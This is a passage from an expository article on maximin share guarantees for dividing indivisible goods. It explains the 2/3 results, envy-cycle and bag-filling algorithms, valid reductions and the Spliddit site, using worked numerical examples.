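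If one bundle of the middle kind has no partner, it adds more than 1/3 to the total loss. The combined number of write-offs and pairs is then less than ℓ − 1/2, so it is at most ℓ − 1, and she can write off the unpaired bundle as well.

The number 2/3 comes from the same count. For a general α, a bundle is enough on its own if it lost at most 1 − α, and it can form half of a pair if it lost at most 1 − α/2. A bundle is therefore unusable only if it lost more than 1 − α/2, and two bundles need to be paired only if they lost more than 2(1 − α) in total. The argument works if both amounts are at least α, the most that one departed bundle can have been worth to her. Each condition gives α ≤ 2/3.

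The lemma always uses the agent's original partition and counts all the bundles removed since the start. If each round instead guaranteed a fraction of the agent's maximin share of the goods still remaining, the losses could multiply from round to round.

Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi also use the procedure to give every agent the maximin share she would have if she had to make 2n − 2 bundles instead of n. Within the same division, one agent can ask for this share while another asks for 2/3 of her ordinary maximin share.

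### The exact factor

Procaccia and Wang found the largest α for which the lemma holds, and called it the density balance parameter, $\rho_n$. Their version of the lemma limits only the total value of the departed goods. With the share set to 1, $\rho_n$ is the largest α such that, for every additive valuation, every set of departed goods R and every ℓ from 0 to n − 1,

$$v(R)\le \ell\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{MMS}(n-\ell,\ M\setminus R)\ge\alpha,$$

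where the second expression is the agent's maximin share when n − ℓ agents divide the remaining goods. Raising α makes the lemma harder to satisfy in two ways, because more value may leave and the remaining bundles must be worth more. The answer is

$$\rho_n=\frac{2k}{3k-1},\qquad k=\text{the largest odd number not above } n.$$

| Number of agents | k | Guaranteed fraction | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
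| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 3 or 4 | 3 | 3/4 | 0.750 |
| 5 or 6 | 5 | 5/7 | 0.714 |
| 7 or 8 | 7 | 7/10 | 0.700 |
| 9 or 10 | 9 | 9/13 | 0.692 |
| 99 or 100 | 99 | 99/148 | 0.669 |

The factor is always above 2/3 and falls towards it as n grows. For two agents it is 1, as in cut and choose.

The formula uses odd numbers because pairing an odd number of bundles leaves one without a partner. Suppose that k = 2ℓ + 1 of the agent's bundles have each lost slightly more than 1 − α. They form ℓ pairs with one left over, so she is one bundle short. Their total loss is more than k(1 − α), while the removed goods are worth at most ℓα = (k − 1)α/2. This is impossible if k(1 − α) is at least (k − 1)α/2, which means α ≤ 2k/(3k − 1). This limit falls as k grows, so the largest odd number up to n determines the factor. The short proof by Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi gives 2n/(3n − 1) for every n, which is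 the same for odd n but slightly lower for even n. With four agents, it gives 8/11, or about 0.727.

The procedure cannot promise more than this. Consider three agents, D, E and F, who divide three large goods and three small ones.

| | p | q | r | x | y | z | Total | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 18 | 6 |
| E and F | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 4 |

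D divides the goods into p, qr and xyz, which she values equally. E and F value these bundles at 3, 6 and 3. With α = 3/4 they accept all three, but only one agent can have qr, so at least one of E and F receives 3 out of 4.

With any higher α, E and F mark only qr, and D has to take one of the other two bundles. If she takes xyz, three goods worth 3 each remain for two agents, and one of them again receives 3. If she takes p, E can have q and x while F has r, y and z, and both reach their full shares. Step 3 has no rule that makes D take the better bundle. For three agents, Amanatidis and colleagues later raised the guarantee to 7/8, partly by comparing such choices. For the general case, they noted that the analysis is tight and expected any improvement on 2/3 to need "drastically new ideas".

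### Choosing who waits

Step 3 requires a set of agents who can all leave with acceptable bundles that no waiting agent has marked. Procaccia and Wang first decided who should wait by looking for the largest group of non-dividers who together had marked no more bundles than the group had members.

Everyone outside this group can be matched to a bundle that nobody in the group marked. By Hall's theorem, a standard result on matchings, this could fail only if some set of outside agents had too few such bundles to choose from. If that set contained only non-dividers, adding it to the group would produce a larger group that still met the condition. The divider can't belong to such a set because she accepts every bundle, and enough of them remain.

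The difficulty is finding the largest group. With n agents there are $2^{n-1}$ sets of non-dividers to check, which is more than 500 million for 30 agents. The running time is therefore polynomial in the number of goods if the number of agents is fixed, but exponential if the number of agents can grow.

Amanatidis and colleagues redesigned this step. Their algorithm first finds a maximum matching, which gives one acceptable bundle each to as many agents as possible. Fast methods for this have existed for decades. If every agent has a bundle, the division is complete. Otherwise, the algorithm starts from each agent without a bundle and goes to every bundle she marked, then to the agents who hold those bundles, then to every bundle they marked, and so on. The agents it starts from or reaches wait, and the others leave with the bundles they hold.

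Here is an example with five agents and bundles a to e, where agent 1 is the divider.

| Agent | Bundles she accepts | Bundle in a maximum matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d, e | c |
| 2 | a | a |
| 3 | a, b | b |
| 4 | b | none |
| 5 | a, d | d |

The chain starts at agent 4, who marked b. Agent 3 holds b and also marked a, which is held by agent 2, who marked only a. So agents 2, 3 and 4 wait, while agent 1 leaves with c and agent 5 with d. The three waiting agents share the goods in a, b and e. Each of them valued c and d at less than 5/7 of her share, so by the lemma she can split the rest into three bundles, each worth at least 5/7 of her share. The original rule would also have made agent 5 wait, because agents 2 to 5 marked only three bundles between them.

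Because the matching is as large as possible, no agent who leaves can take a bundle that a waiting agent marked. Suppose a chain led to a bundle that nobody held. Each agent along the chain could then swap her bundle for the next one, and the agent at the start would gain a bundle. This would match one more agent, so the matching would not have been maximum. Every bundle that a waiting agent marked therefore has a holder, and the chain leads to her, so she waits too.

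The same reasoning shows that the divider never waits. If an agent has no bundle, some bundle has no holder, and the divider accepts that bundle. No chain can reach her, because it could then continue to the bundle without a holder, which is impossible.

Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi proved that the set of waiting agents does not depend on which maximum matching the algorithm finds. They also showed that no other way of doing step 3 could satisfy any of these agents in the same round, so the method always satisfies as many agents as the rule allows.

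Estimating the agents' shares was a second obstacle to a fast algorithm, besides the search for a group. Both algorithms estimate the shares with an approximation scheme, to within a chosen error ε. Procaccia and Wang wanted to guarantee the full 2/3, so they made ε small enough for the error to fit within the gap between $\rho_n$ and 2/3. The gap narrows as n grows, so ε must shrink to about 1/(3n), and the scheme then no longer runs in polynomial time. Amanatidis and colleagues keep ε fixed and accept a guarantee of 2/3 − ε. With that change and the new matching step, their algorithm runs in polynomial time for any number of agents.

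### A guarantee for Spliddit

Kurokawa and colleagues had a practical reason to search for a fraction that is always possible. They report that they could find no satisfactory way for the Spliddit website to divide indivisible goods among more than two people, even after asking leading experts.

The site opened on 4 November 2014 and attracted almost 20,000 visitors in its first week, according to Goldman and Procaccia (2014), in *Spliddit*.

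Spliddit used a general solver for integer programs, rather than the recursive procedure, to find the largest fraction α that its users could all receive. The solver can be slow on large inputs, but it finds the best α for the values that users entered. Goldman and Procaccia believed that this α would always be 1 in practice. The theorem let them promise at least 2/3 without relying on that belief, and they describe 2/3 as an "indisputable fairness guarantee".

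A high α did not always make the result look fair. *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) quotes an email from January 2016 in which a user had tested Spliddit with three people and five goods, each worth 200 points to everyone. Spliddit gave three goods to one person and one to each of the others. Any division of five goods into three bundles has a bundle with at most one good, so each maximin share was 200 points and everyone had received theirs. Spliddit then maximised the total value, but every division of the goods totalled 1,000 points, so this step did not favour the more even split of two, two and one.

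On 24 May 2016, Spliddit switched to the allocation with the highest product of the users' values. In the user's example, this gives two goods each to two of the people and one to the third. The new method guarantees each of $n$ people only $2/(1+\sqrt{4n-3})$ of their maximin share, which is 1/2 for three people and 1/3 for seven. On the 1,281 real divisions that Caragiannis and colleagues had recorded from the site, however, it gave everyone their full share in more than 95% of cases and never gave anyone less than 3/4 of it.

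## Two thirds by ordering the goods and rotating bundles

A simpler algorithm reaches 2/3 without asking anyone to divide the goods. It hands out the goods one at a time, from most to least valuable, giving each to an agent whom nobody envies. It sometimes rotates whole bundles among agents so that such an agent always exists. Barman and Krishnamurthy built it in *Approximation Algorithms for Maximin Fair Division* (2017) from two earlier results, a reduction to the case where all agents rank the goods in the same order and a procedure for limiting envy.

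### Why it is enough to consider one ranking

In an ordered instance, all agents rank the goods in the same order, $g_1, g_2, \dots$, from most to least valuable, although they may disagree about how much each good is worth. The running example is an ordered instance. Bouveret and Lemaître found a way to turn any other instance into an ordered one and to bring the solution back:

1. Sort each agent's values from highest to lowest, and treat her j-th highest value as her value for $g_j$.
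2. Find an allocation for this ordered instance.
3. Let the agents pick from the real goods. The agent who received $g_1$ picks first, the agent who received $g_2$ picks second, and so on. Each takes her favourite among the goods that are left.

Here is an example with two agents, whose maximin shares are both 9.

| | Car | Piano | Ring | Clock | Values for $g_1$ to $g_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
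| Agent 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 8, 5, 4, 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 7, 6, 3, 2 |

In the ordered instance, agent 1 can have $g_1$ and $g_4$, worth 8 + 1 = 9, while agent 2 has $g_2$ and $g_3$, worth 6 + 3 = 9. The picking order is therefore 1, 2, 2, 1. Agent 1 takes the car, agent 2 takes the ring and then the piano, and agent 1 takes the clock. Agent 1 still has 9, and agent 2 now has 13.

In step 3, each agent gets a bundle worth at least as much to her as her bundle in the ordered instance. At the j-th turn, only j − 1 goods are gone, so at least one of the picker's j favourite goods is still there. The good she picks is worth at least her j-th highest value, which is the value of $g_j$ to her in the ordered instance. Summing over her turns gives the claim. Her maximin share is the same in both instances, because it depends only on the list of her values and not on which good has which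 value. An α-MMS allocation of the ordered instance therefore produces an α-MMS allocation of the original.

This makes ordered instances the hardest for maximin shares. Agent 2 gained 4 in the example because agent 1's first choice was the car, which agent 2 liked least. When everyone has the same ranking, each pick removes the good that all the others wanted most. Bouveret and Lemaître saw a similar effect for envy in their experiments. With three agents and six goods, 933 of 1,000 random instances had an allocation in which nobody envied anyone, but only 374 of their ordered versions did.

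The reduction also shows that full shares are always possible when all agents have the same list of values but attach them to different goods, because the ordered version gives everyone the same valuation. *Maximin Shares Under Cardinality Constraints* (2021) extends the reduction to agents who may take only a limited number of goods from each category by sorting the values within each category.

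### Envy cycles

The second idea, rotating bundles, comes from *On Approximately Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Lipton, Markakis and colleagues, 2004). The procedure hands out goods one by one and tracks envy in a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent whose bundle she prefers to her own. If arrows form a ring, called an envy cycle, each agent in it takes the bundle of the agent she points to.

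Suppose that agent 1 values three goods at 5, 4 and 3, and agent 2 values them at 9, 4 and 3. Agent 1 receives the first good and agent 2 the second. Agent 2 envies agent 1, so the third good goes to agent 2. Agent 1 now values her own bundle at 5 and agent 2's at 7, while agent 2 values her own at 7 and agent 1's at 9, so they swap bundles and both gain.

Such a rotation reduces the number of arrows. The bundles only change owners, so each agent outside the ring envies the same number of agents as before. Each agent in the ring gets a bundle she prefers to her old one, so she envies no additional bundles, and she no longer envies the one she just received. Repeated rotations therefore eventually remove every ring. Some agent is then envied by nobody, because if every agent had an arrow pointing to her, following arrows backwards would eventually reach the same agent twice, which would mean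 a ring remained.

The procedure gives the next good to an unenvied agent. Others may then envy her, but they would stop if she gave up that good. The final allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1), meaning that any agent's envy of another would disappear if one good were removed from the other's bundle. Each new good adds fewer than n arrows and each rotation removes at least one, so with m goods the procedure takes at most on the order of $mn^3$ steps.

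### Why EF1 is not enough

An EF1 allocation can leave an agent with very little of her maximin share. Suppose three agents all value five goods at 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Each maximin share is 3, because the three small goods together are worth as much as one large good. If the procedure hands out the small goods first, each agent gets one of them. Two agents then get a large good each, and the third has only her small good, worth 1. The allocation is EF1, since she would not envy either of the others if their large good were removed, but she has only a third of her share.

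Barman and Krishnamurthy give a version of this example for every n, in which one agent receives 1/n of her share. *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* (2018) gives a short proof that EF1 allocations can't do worse. For any agent, the proof removes from each of the other n − 1 bundles the good whose removal ends her envy. Every bundle is then worth at most as much to her as her own, so the remaining goods are worth at most n times her bundle. Only n − 1 goods are missing, so at least one bundle of her MMS partition is still complete, and the remaining goods are worth at least her maximin share.

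If the procedure starts with the large goods instead, two agents get one each and the third gets all the small ones, so each agent's bundle is worth 3.

### Starting with the most valuable good

Barman and Krishnamurthy's algorithm runs the envy-cycle procedure on the ordered instance, from $g_1$ down to the last good. Its steps on the running example are as follows, with ties between unenvied agents broken alphabetically.

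| Good | Unenvied agents | Goes to | Values of A, B and C afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | A, B, C | A | 5, 0, 0 |
| $g_2$ | B, C | B | 5, 5, 0 |
| $g_3$ | C | C | 5, 5, 3 |
| $g_4$ | B, C | B | 5, 7, 3 |
| $g_5$ | C | C | 5, 7, 5 |
| $g_6$ | A, C | A | 7, 7, 5 |
| $g_7$ | B, C | B | 7, 9, 5 |
| $g_8$ | C | C | 7, 9, 7 |
| $g_9$ | A, C | A | 9, 9, 7 |
| $g_{10}$ | B, C | B | 9, 11, 7 |
| $g_{11}$ | C | C | 9, 11, 9 |

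No rings form, and all three agents receive at least their full share of 9, although the algorithm guarantees only 3/4 of it, or 6.75.

The descending order strengthens the limit on envy. The last good added to a bundle is now also its least valuable, so removing that good would eliminate any other agent's envy of the bundle. This property is called envy-freeness up to any good, or EFX.

EFX by itself guarantees only 4/7 of the maximin share when there are four or more agents, and for large n it can't guarantee more than about 0.5914 of it. *Comparing Approximate Relaxations of Envy-Freeness* includes an example that amounts to four agents who value twelve goods identically, with four goods worth 8, four worth 4 and four worth 1. Each agent's maximin share is 8 + 4 + 1 = 13. The bundles 8 + 8, 8 + 8, 4 + 4 + 4 and 4 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 are EFX, but the last is worth only 8. Barman and Krishnamurthy's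 algorithm would give each agent one good of each kind. Their proof therefore has to use how the algorithm places the large goods as well as the limit on envy.

### The proof of 2n/(3n − 1)

For any agent, let x be the value of her final bundle to her and μ her maximin share. A good is large if she values it at more than x/2, and small otherwise.

**Bundles with a small good.** Any other bundle that contains a small good is worth at most 3x/2 to her. Without its least valuable good it is worth at most x, by EFX, and that good is worth at most x/2. If all the other bundles contain a small good, then all the goods together are worth at most

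$$x+(n-1)\cdot\frac{3x}{2}=\frac{(3n-1)\,x}{2}.$$

They are also worth at least nμ, so x is at least 2n/(3n − 1) times μ.

Bundles with only large goods can be worth more than 3x/2, so they need a different argument. Suppose ℓ of the other agents hold such bundles. The proof shows that some ℓ bundles of her MMS partition are worth at least as much in total as these ℓ bundles. The other n − ℓ bundles of her MMS partition, each worth at least μ, are then worth no more in total than the other n − ℓ bundles of the allocation. The calculation above now applies with n − ℓ in place of n, which gives an even higher fraction.

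The first n goods go to n different bundles, because an agent with nothing envies everyone who has something. After that, a bundle that already has two goods never receives a large one. Just before a bundle receives its third good, our agent doesn't envy it, so she values her own bundle at least as much as the two goods already in it. Each of those two is worth at least as much to her as the third. Her value never falls, so the third good is worth at most x/2 and is therefore small.

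Each further large good must therefore join a good that is alone in its bundle. All agents rank the goods in the same order, so an agent with one good envies every agent who has a single better one. Among these agents, only the holder of the least valuable good can be unenvied, with ties broken by position in the ranking. So $g_{n+1}$ joins $g_n$, $g_{n+2}$ joins $g_{n-1}$, and so on, while the most valuable goods stay alone.

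**Why no arrangement is more even.** However the large goods are sorted into n bundles, the ℓ most valuable bundles are worth at least as much in total as the ℓ most valuable in the algorithm's arrangement. To see this, start from any other arrangement and change it step by step:

- If a bundle is empty, move a good into it from a bundle with several.
- If a good that the algorithm leaves alone shares a bundle, exchange it for a less valuable good that is alone.
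- If a bundle has three or more goods, move the least valuable one to a bundle with a single good that the algorithm would have paired.
- When only pairs remain to be fixed, match the most valuable good with the least valuable, the second most valuable with the second least, and so on.

None of these steps moves the values of two bundles further apart, so none can raise the total value of the ℓ most valuable bundles. Only the third step requires the definition of a large good. By EFX, a good that the algorithm pairs is worth at most x. The two or more goods that stay behind are each worth more than x/2, so together they are worth more than x.

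The steps end with the algorithm's arrangement. Applying these steps to the large goods in the agent's MMS partition gives the ℓ bundles that the proof needs.

### What the algorithm needs to know

The algorithm sorts values, compares bundles and looks for rings, but doesn't need anyone's maximin share. It therefore guarantees 2n/(3n − 1) in polynomial time, whereas the algorithm by Amanatidis and colleagues has to estimate the shares and so guarantees only 2/3 − ε. When all agents have the same values, the unenvied agent is the one with the least valuable bundle. The algorithm is then the same as Graham's rule for scheduling jobs on identical machines, which takes the jobs from longest to shortest and gives each one to the machine with the least work so far. Lipton and colleagues also discuss this rule.

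If the original instance was not ordered, the final picking step preserves the guarantee but may create envy that removing one good does not eliminate. Suppose agent 1 values six goods at 10, 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. In the ordered instance, agent 2 has $g_1$, agent 3 has $g_2$ and $g_3$, and agent 1 has the rest, worth 3 to her. She envies agent 3, but would not if $g_2$ were removed. If agent 2's favourite in the original instance is one of the goods that agent 1 values at 1, agent 3 may pick both of the goods that agent 1 values at 10. Agent 1 still gets 3, but would envy agent 3 even if one of those two goods were removed.

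Akrami and Rathi (2024) proved in *Achieving Maximin Share and EFX/EF1 Guarantees Simultaneously* that every instance has an allocation that is both EF1 and 2/3-MMS. *Simultaneous Ordinal Maximin Share and Envy-Based Guarantees* (2026) also uses envy cycles to complete the allocation. It combines EF1 in ordered instances with an easier target, the maximin share an agent would have if she had to make $4\lceil n/3\rceil$ bundles instead of n.

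### Two passes and an exchange

Kurokawa and colleagues independently used envy cycles for their 2018 proof, but without first ordering the goods. Their factor γ is the same as in the 2014 proof, 2k/(3k − 1), where k is the largest odd number up to n. The algorithm works as follows:

1. If an agent values a single good at γ of her maximin share or more, she takes it and leaves. This repeats until there is no such agent.
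2. If only two agents remain, they use cut and choose.
3. The remaining agents each pick their favourite available good, in a fixed order.
4. They each pick a second good, in the opposite order.
5. If an agent's second pick and two unclaimed goods are together worth γ of her share or more, she gives back her first pick, takes those three goods and leaves. The others return their goods and go back to step 3.
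6. The envy-cycle procedure hands out the remaining goods, in any order.

On the running example, this produces the same values as before: 9 for A, 11 for B and 9 for C.

Step 1 is safe because removing one agent and one good never lowers anyone else's maximin share. Step 2 gives the last two agents their full shares, so the rest of the proof can assume at least three agents.

To see what the other steps prevent, suppose an agent whose share is 1 ends up with less than γ. Let p and q be the values of her first and second picks. Her value never falls in step 6, so p + q is less than γ. She picked the better good first, so q is less than γ/2.

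Every good unclaimed after step 4 is worth at most q to her, because otherwise she would have picked it. Before step 6 adds such a good to a bundle, she doesn't envy that bundle, so it is worth less than γ to her. Afterwards it is worth less than γ + q. Like the descending order in Barman and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, the two passes ensure that the goods left for the envy-cycle procedure are small enough.

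The opposite orders limit how much the other agents' picks can be worth to her. An agent who was ahead of her in step 3 took a first good worth less than γ to her, because of step 1. That agent's second pick came after hers, so it is worth at most q, and the pair is worth less than γ + q. If both passes had used the same order, the second good could have been worth as much as p. An agent behind her in step 3 has two goods worth at most p each. A separate counting argument shows that p is less than 1/2, so this pair is worth less than 1.

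*Comparing the Fairness of Recursively Balanced Picking Sequences* (Celine, Suksompong and Yuen, 2026) studies procedures in which every agent picks once in each round. It finds that the best maximin share guarantee comes from letting the agent who picks last in the first round go first in all later rounds, a similar way of making up for a late first pick.

All n bundles must be worth at least n to our agent in total. Hers is worth less than γ, and each of the others is worth at most 1 or γ + q, whichever is larger. This is possible only if

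$$q>\frac{n}{n-1}\,(1-\gamma).$$

For odd n, the right-hand side is exactly γ/2. Since q is less than γ/2, no agent can fall short of the guarantee. For even n, this calculation alone proves only a factor of 2n/(3n − 1), the same as Barman and Krishnamurthy's. With four agents and γ = 3/4, for example, it does not rule out a q between 1/3 and 3/8.

The exchange in step 5 deals with this gap. If our agent is still present in step 6, her second pick and any two unclaimed goods are together worth less than γ to her. With four agents, the two best unclaimed goods are therefore worth less than 3/4 − 1/3 = 5/12 in total, so most bundles that grow in step 6 end up well below γ + q. When another agent leaves with three goods, at most one of them is worth more than q to our agent, and that one is worth at most p, so the three are worth at most p + 2q, which is less than γ + q.

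This rules out every case in which her bundle and at least two others are neither among these sets of three nor pairs that she valued at γ or more. In the remaining cases, Kurokawa and colleagues count how the goods in those sets and pairs can be spread over her MMS partition. For four agents, part of the count is a brute-force calculation that they leave out of the paper.

The 2018 factor is higher than Barman and Krishnamurthy's only when n is even. With four agents it is 3/4 compared with 8/11, and with six it is 5/7 compared with 12/17.

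Achieving the higher factor takes more computation. Steps 1, 2 and 5 require the agents' maximin shares or MMS partitions, so the polynomial-time version of the 2018 algorithm has to approximate them and guarantees only (1 − ε)γ.

Both factors fall towards 2/3 because the last good added to a bundle may be worth up to half as much as an agent's own bundle. Nearly all the other bundles could then be worth 1.5 times as much to her as her own, and if the average value of those bundles is about 1, hers is worth about 2/3. If the last good were never worth more than a third of her own bundle, the same calculation would give at least 3/4.

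## Two thirds by removing large goods and filling bags

Most later records use a method with two stages. First, some agents leave with one or two large goods each, chosen so that this never harms anyone else. The remaining agents then share the smaller goods by adding them to a bag one at a time until someone accepts it. Heidari and colleagues call this the "classical framework". Its simplest form gives a much shorter proof of the 2/3 guarantee than the two earlier ones.

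### Valid reductions

In the divide-and-match procedure of 2014, a departing agent could lower the maximin shares of those who stayed, and a lemma had to limit the total damage. A valid reduction does no such damage. Suppose that agent i takes a bundle S and leaves. This is a valid reduction for a target α if

$$v_i(S)\ge \alpha\cdot \mathrm{MMS}_i(n,M)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{MMS}_j(n-1,\,M\setminus S)\ \ge\ \mathrm{MMS}_j(n,M)\ \text{ for every other agent } j.$$

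The first condition means that S is enough for agent i. The second means that when the other n − 1 agents divide the remaining goods, none of their maximin shares is lower than before. Giving S to agent i and dividing the rest by an α-MMS allocation of the smaller instance therefore produces an α-MMS allocation of the original.

Ghodsi, Haji Aghayi and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods*, use this to narrow the problem to instances that allow no valid reduction. If some instances had no α-MMS allocation, at least one of them would have the fewest agents. A valid reduction would turn that instance into one with even fewer agents, which would have an α-MMS allocation, and adding S back would give an α-MMS allocation for the original. So that instance can't allow a valid reduction.

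The simplest reduction removes one agent and one good, and it never lowers a remaining agent's MMS. The removed good belonged to one of the n bundles in her original MMS partition. Spreading that bundle's other goods over the rest leaves n − 1 bundles, each worth at least her old share. An agent who values a single good at α or more can therefore take it and leave.

Removing two goods is riskier, because they may come from different bundles. If three agents divide three equally valuable goods, each agent's maximin share is the value of one good. If one agent leaves with two of them, the other two agents have one good to divide, and their maximin shares fall to 0.

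In an ordered instance, the pair $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$ is always safe to remove. Any other agent's MMS partition has n bundles, so by the pigeonhole principle some bundle P contains two of the n + 1 most valuable goods. She swaps each of $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$ that is not already in P for one of these two goods, choosing one that isn't itself $g_n$ or $g_{n+1}$. The good she moves out of P is one of $g_1$ to $g_{n-1}$, so it is worth at least as much as the good it replaces, and no bundle except P loses value. When $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$ are removed, she spreads the rest of P over the other n − 1 bundles, which are all still worth at least her share.

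In the running example, agent C can reach 9 three times with the following bundles:

- $g_1$, $g_4$ and $g_5$, worth 5 + 2 + 2
- $g_2$, $g_6$, $g_7$ and $g_8$, worth 3 + 2 + 2 + 2
- $g_3$, $g_9$, $g_{10}$ and $g_{11}$, worth 3 + 2 + 2 + 2

With three agents, the pair is $g_3$ and $g_4$. The first bundle contains two of the top four goods, one of which is $g_4$. If someone else took the pair, C would replace $g_3$ with $g_1$. She would then have two bundles worth 9 and 11, with $g_5$ left over.

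Akrami and Garg give another condition for safely removing a pair that does not depend on the ranking. An agent's MMS does not fall if someone else takes two goods that together are worth no more to her than her MMS. If both goods came from the same bundle of her MMS partition, she gives up that bundle and keeps the others intact. If they came from different bundles, she merges what is left of the two, which is still worth at least her MMS because the two bundles were worth at least twice that and lost at most one MMS. Ghodsi and colleagues observed that, once no valid reduction is possible, any pair that one agent would accept must therefore be worth more than a full MMS to some other agent.

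### Filling a bag

The second stage resembles the moving-knife method for cakes, which Dubins and Spanier proposed in 1961. A knife moves slowly across the cake until someone calls "stop" and takes the piece it has passed over. Ghodsi and colleagues adapted this to indivisible goods and called their version the bag filling algorithm. Goods go into an empty bag one at a time, in any order, until some agent values the bag at the target or more. She takes it and leaves, and the others start a new bag. If several agents accept the bag at once, any of them can have it.

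Bag filling adds one whole good at a time, so it cannot always stop exactly at the target, as a moving knife can. The bag's value to a remaining agent can therefore exceed the target, but by less than that agent's value for the last good added.

Suppose that each of the n agents has a maximin share of 1 and values no good at more than δ. Bag filling then gives everyone at least 1 − δ. Before the last good goes into a bag, every agent present values the bag at less than 1 − δ, since otherwise one of them would already have taken it. The last good adds at most δ, so each agent who stays values the bag at less than 1. She valued all the goods together at n or more at the start, so after k agents have left with bags, she values the remaining goods at n − k or more. This is at least 1 as long as anyone is waiting, so the next bag can reach 1 − δ. The last agent also takes any goods left over.

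Together with the removal of single goods, this proves a guarantee of 1/2:

1. While some agent values a single good at 1/2 or more, she takes it and leaves.
2. The remaining agents fill bags with a target of 1/2.

After step 1, every good is worth less than 1/2 to each remaining agent, and no remaining agent's maximin share has fallen. A bag that someone else takes in step 2 is worth less than 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 to the remaining agents, so enough value is left for them.

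In the running example, each agent's share is 9, so half a share is 4.5. A takes $g_1$, worth 5 to her, and B takes $g_2$, also worth 5 to her. C gets everything else, which she values at 19. The guarantee holds, but two of the three agents receive little more than half of their shares.

### The algorithm for two thirds

For a target of 2/3, bag filling works if every good is worth less than 1/3, but removing single goods only ensures that every good is worth less than 2/3. A good worth between 1/3 and 2/3 is too small to satisfy an agent on its own and too large to be the last good added to a bag.

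Garg, McGlaughlin and Taki (2019) solved this in *Approximating Maximin Share Allocations* by ordering the instance first. They wanted a proof that makes it easy to see why the method works. Mehta's university lecture *Fair Division w/ Indivisible Items* (2020) describes a slightly simpler form of the algorithm. In the steps below, n is the number of agents who remain, and the remaining goods are renumbered after each removal.

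1. Each agent rescales her values so that all the remaining goods are worth n to her in total.
2. If some agent values $g_1$ at 2/3 or more, she takes it and leaves. The others go back to step 1.
3. If some agent values $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$ together at 2/3 or more, she takes both and leaves. The others go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, the goods $g_1$ to $g_n$ each go into a separate bag. The agents fill one bag at a time with the loose goods, which are those ranked after $g_n$, until someone values it at 2/3 or more. She takes the bag and leaves.

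The algorithm doesn't need to compute maximin shares, because after step 1 each agent's proportional share is 1. Her maximin share is then at most 1, so a bundle she values at 2/3 gives her at least 2/3 of it. The removals in steps 2 and 3 don't lower the maximin shares of the remaining agents, so an agent who accepts a bundle in a later round still receives at least 2/3 of her original maximin share.

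We still have to show that step 4 never runs out of goods. When the algorithm reaches this step, everyone values each good at less than 2/3, and $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$ together at less than 2/3. Since $g_{n+1}$ is the less valuable of the two, it is worth less than 1/3, and so is every loose good.

No bag is acceptable with only its first good, so each bag gets at least one loose good. Before the last loose good is added, the bag is worth less than 2/3 to every remaining agent. That good is worth less than 1/3, so the full bag is worth less than 1 to each agent who stays. As in ordinary bag filling, after k agents have left with bags, the remaining goods are worth at least n − k to each remaining agent.

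Not all of these goods are available for the next bag, because n − k − 1 of them are the first goods of the other bags. Each of those is worth less than 2/3 to her. The next bag and the loose goods together are therefore worth at least

$$(n-k)-\frac{2}{3}(n-k-1)\ =\ 1+\frac{n-k-1}{3}\ \ge\ 1.$$

Adding enough loose goods will thus raise the bag's value to 2/3 for her, unless another agent accepts it first. Every agent eventually receives a bag, which completes the proof. Any leftover loose goods can go to anyone. If the original instance was not ordered, a final picking step follows, as in Barman and Krishnamurthy's algorithm.

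Heidari and colleagues explain that putting the largest goods into the bags first spreads these goods evenly and prevents any of them from being added last, which would make a bag too valuable to the remaining agents.

In the running example, a bundle must be worth 6 to be acceptable. The first good is worth only 5 to everyone, and $g_3$ and $g_4$ together are worth 5 to A, 4 to B and 5 to C, so the algorithm goes straight to step 4.

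| Bag | Value to A | Value to B | Value to C | Taken by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$, $g_4$ | 7 | 7 | 7 | A |
| $g_2$, $g_5$ | – | 7 | 5 | B |
| $g_3$, $g_6$ to $g_{11}$ | – | – | 15 | C |

All three agents accept the first bag, and A takes it. Only B accepts the second, so B takes it. C values those two bags at 7 and 5, both less than her share of 9, and ends up with goods she values at 15.

The published version finds the goods to remove differently. Garg and colleagues call a good medium if at least one agent values it at 1/3 or more but nobody values it at 2/3 or more. Agents who value single goods at 2/3 or more leave in groups, and a maximum matching gives each of them one such good. If more than n medium goods then remain, the two least valuable go to an agent who values each at 1/3 or more. Such an agent exists because anyone who values the lowest-ranked medium good at 1/3 or more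 values the next one up at least as much. These two goods may rank lower than $g_n$ and $g_{n+1}$, but the pigeonhole argument still works because the goods that replace them in other bundles are at least as valuable. Once at most n medium goods are left, each goes into its own bag, and small goods fill the bags.

Ghodsi and colleagues had already sketched a proof of 2/3 that uses bag filling without ordering the goods. Before the bag filling starts, some agents each receive one good worth at least 1/3 to them. When several agents accept the same bag, rules based partly on who envies whom determine which of them gets it. These rules are unnecessary when the instance is ordered.

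### Why the argument stops at two thirds

According to Ghodsi and colleagues, many researchers had come to believe that 2/3 was the best possible guarantee, because most of the methods that proved it could not give more. The bag-filling proof also gives 2/3.

Replace 2/3 with a general target α. Both reductions remain valid, since neither proof depends on α. When no agent can use them, every good is worth less than α and every good after $g_n$ is worth less than α/2. A bag is worth less than α to the other agents before its last good goes in, and less than

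$$\alpha+\frac{\alpha}{2}=\frac{3\alpha}{2}$$

afterwards. The proof needs this to be at most 1, so that each departing agent removes no more than one share's worth of goods, and this means α ≤ 2/3.

With a target of 3/4, the limit on a bag's value is 9/8, and bags can come close to it. Suppose two agents both value six goods at 37, 37, 37, 37, 26 and 26. Each maximin share is 100, so the target is 75. Neither reduction applies, because $g_1$ is worth 37 and the pair $g_2$ and $g_3$ is worth 74. The first bag starts with a good worth 37. If the next two goods added are also worth 37 each, the second one raises the bag's value from 74, just below the target, to 111.

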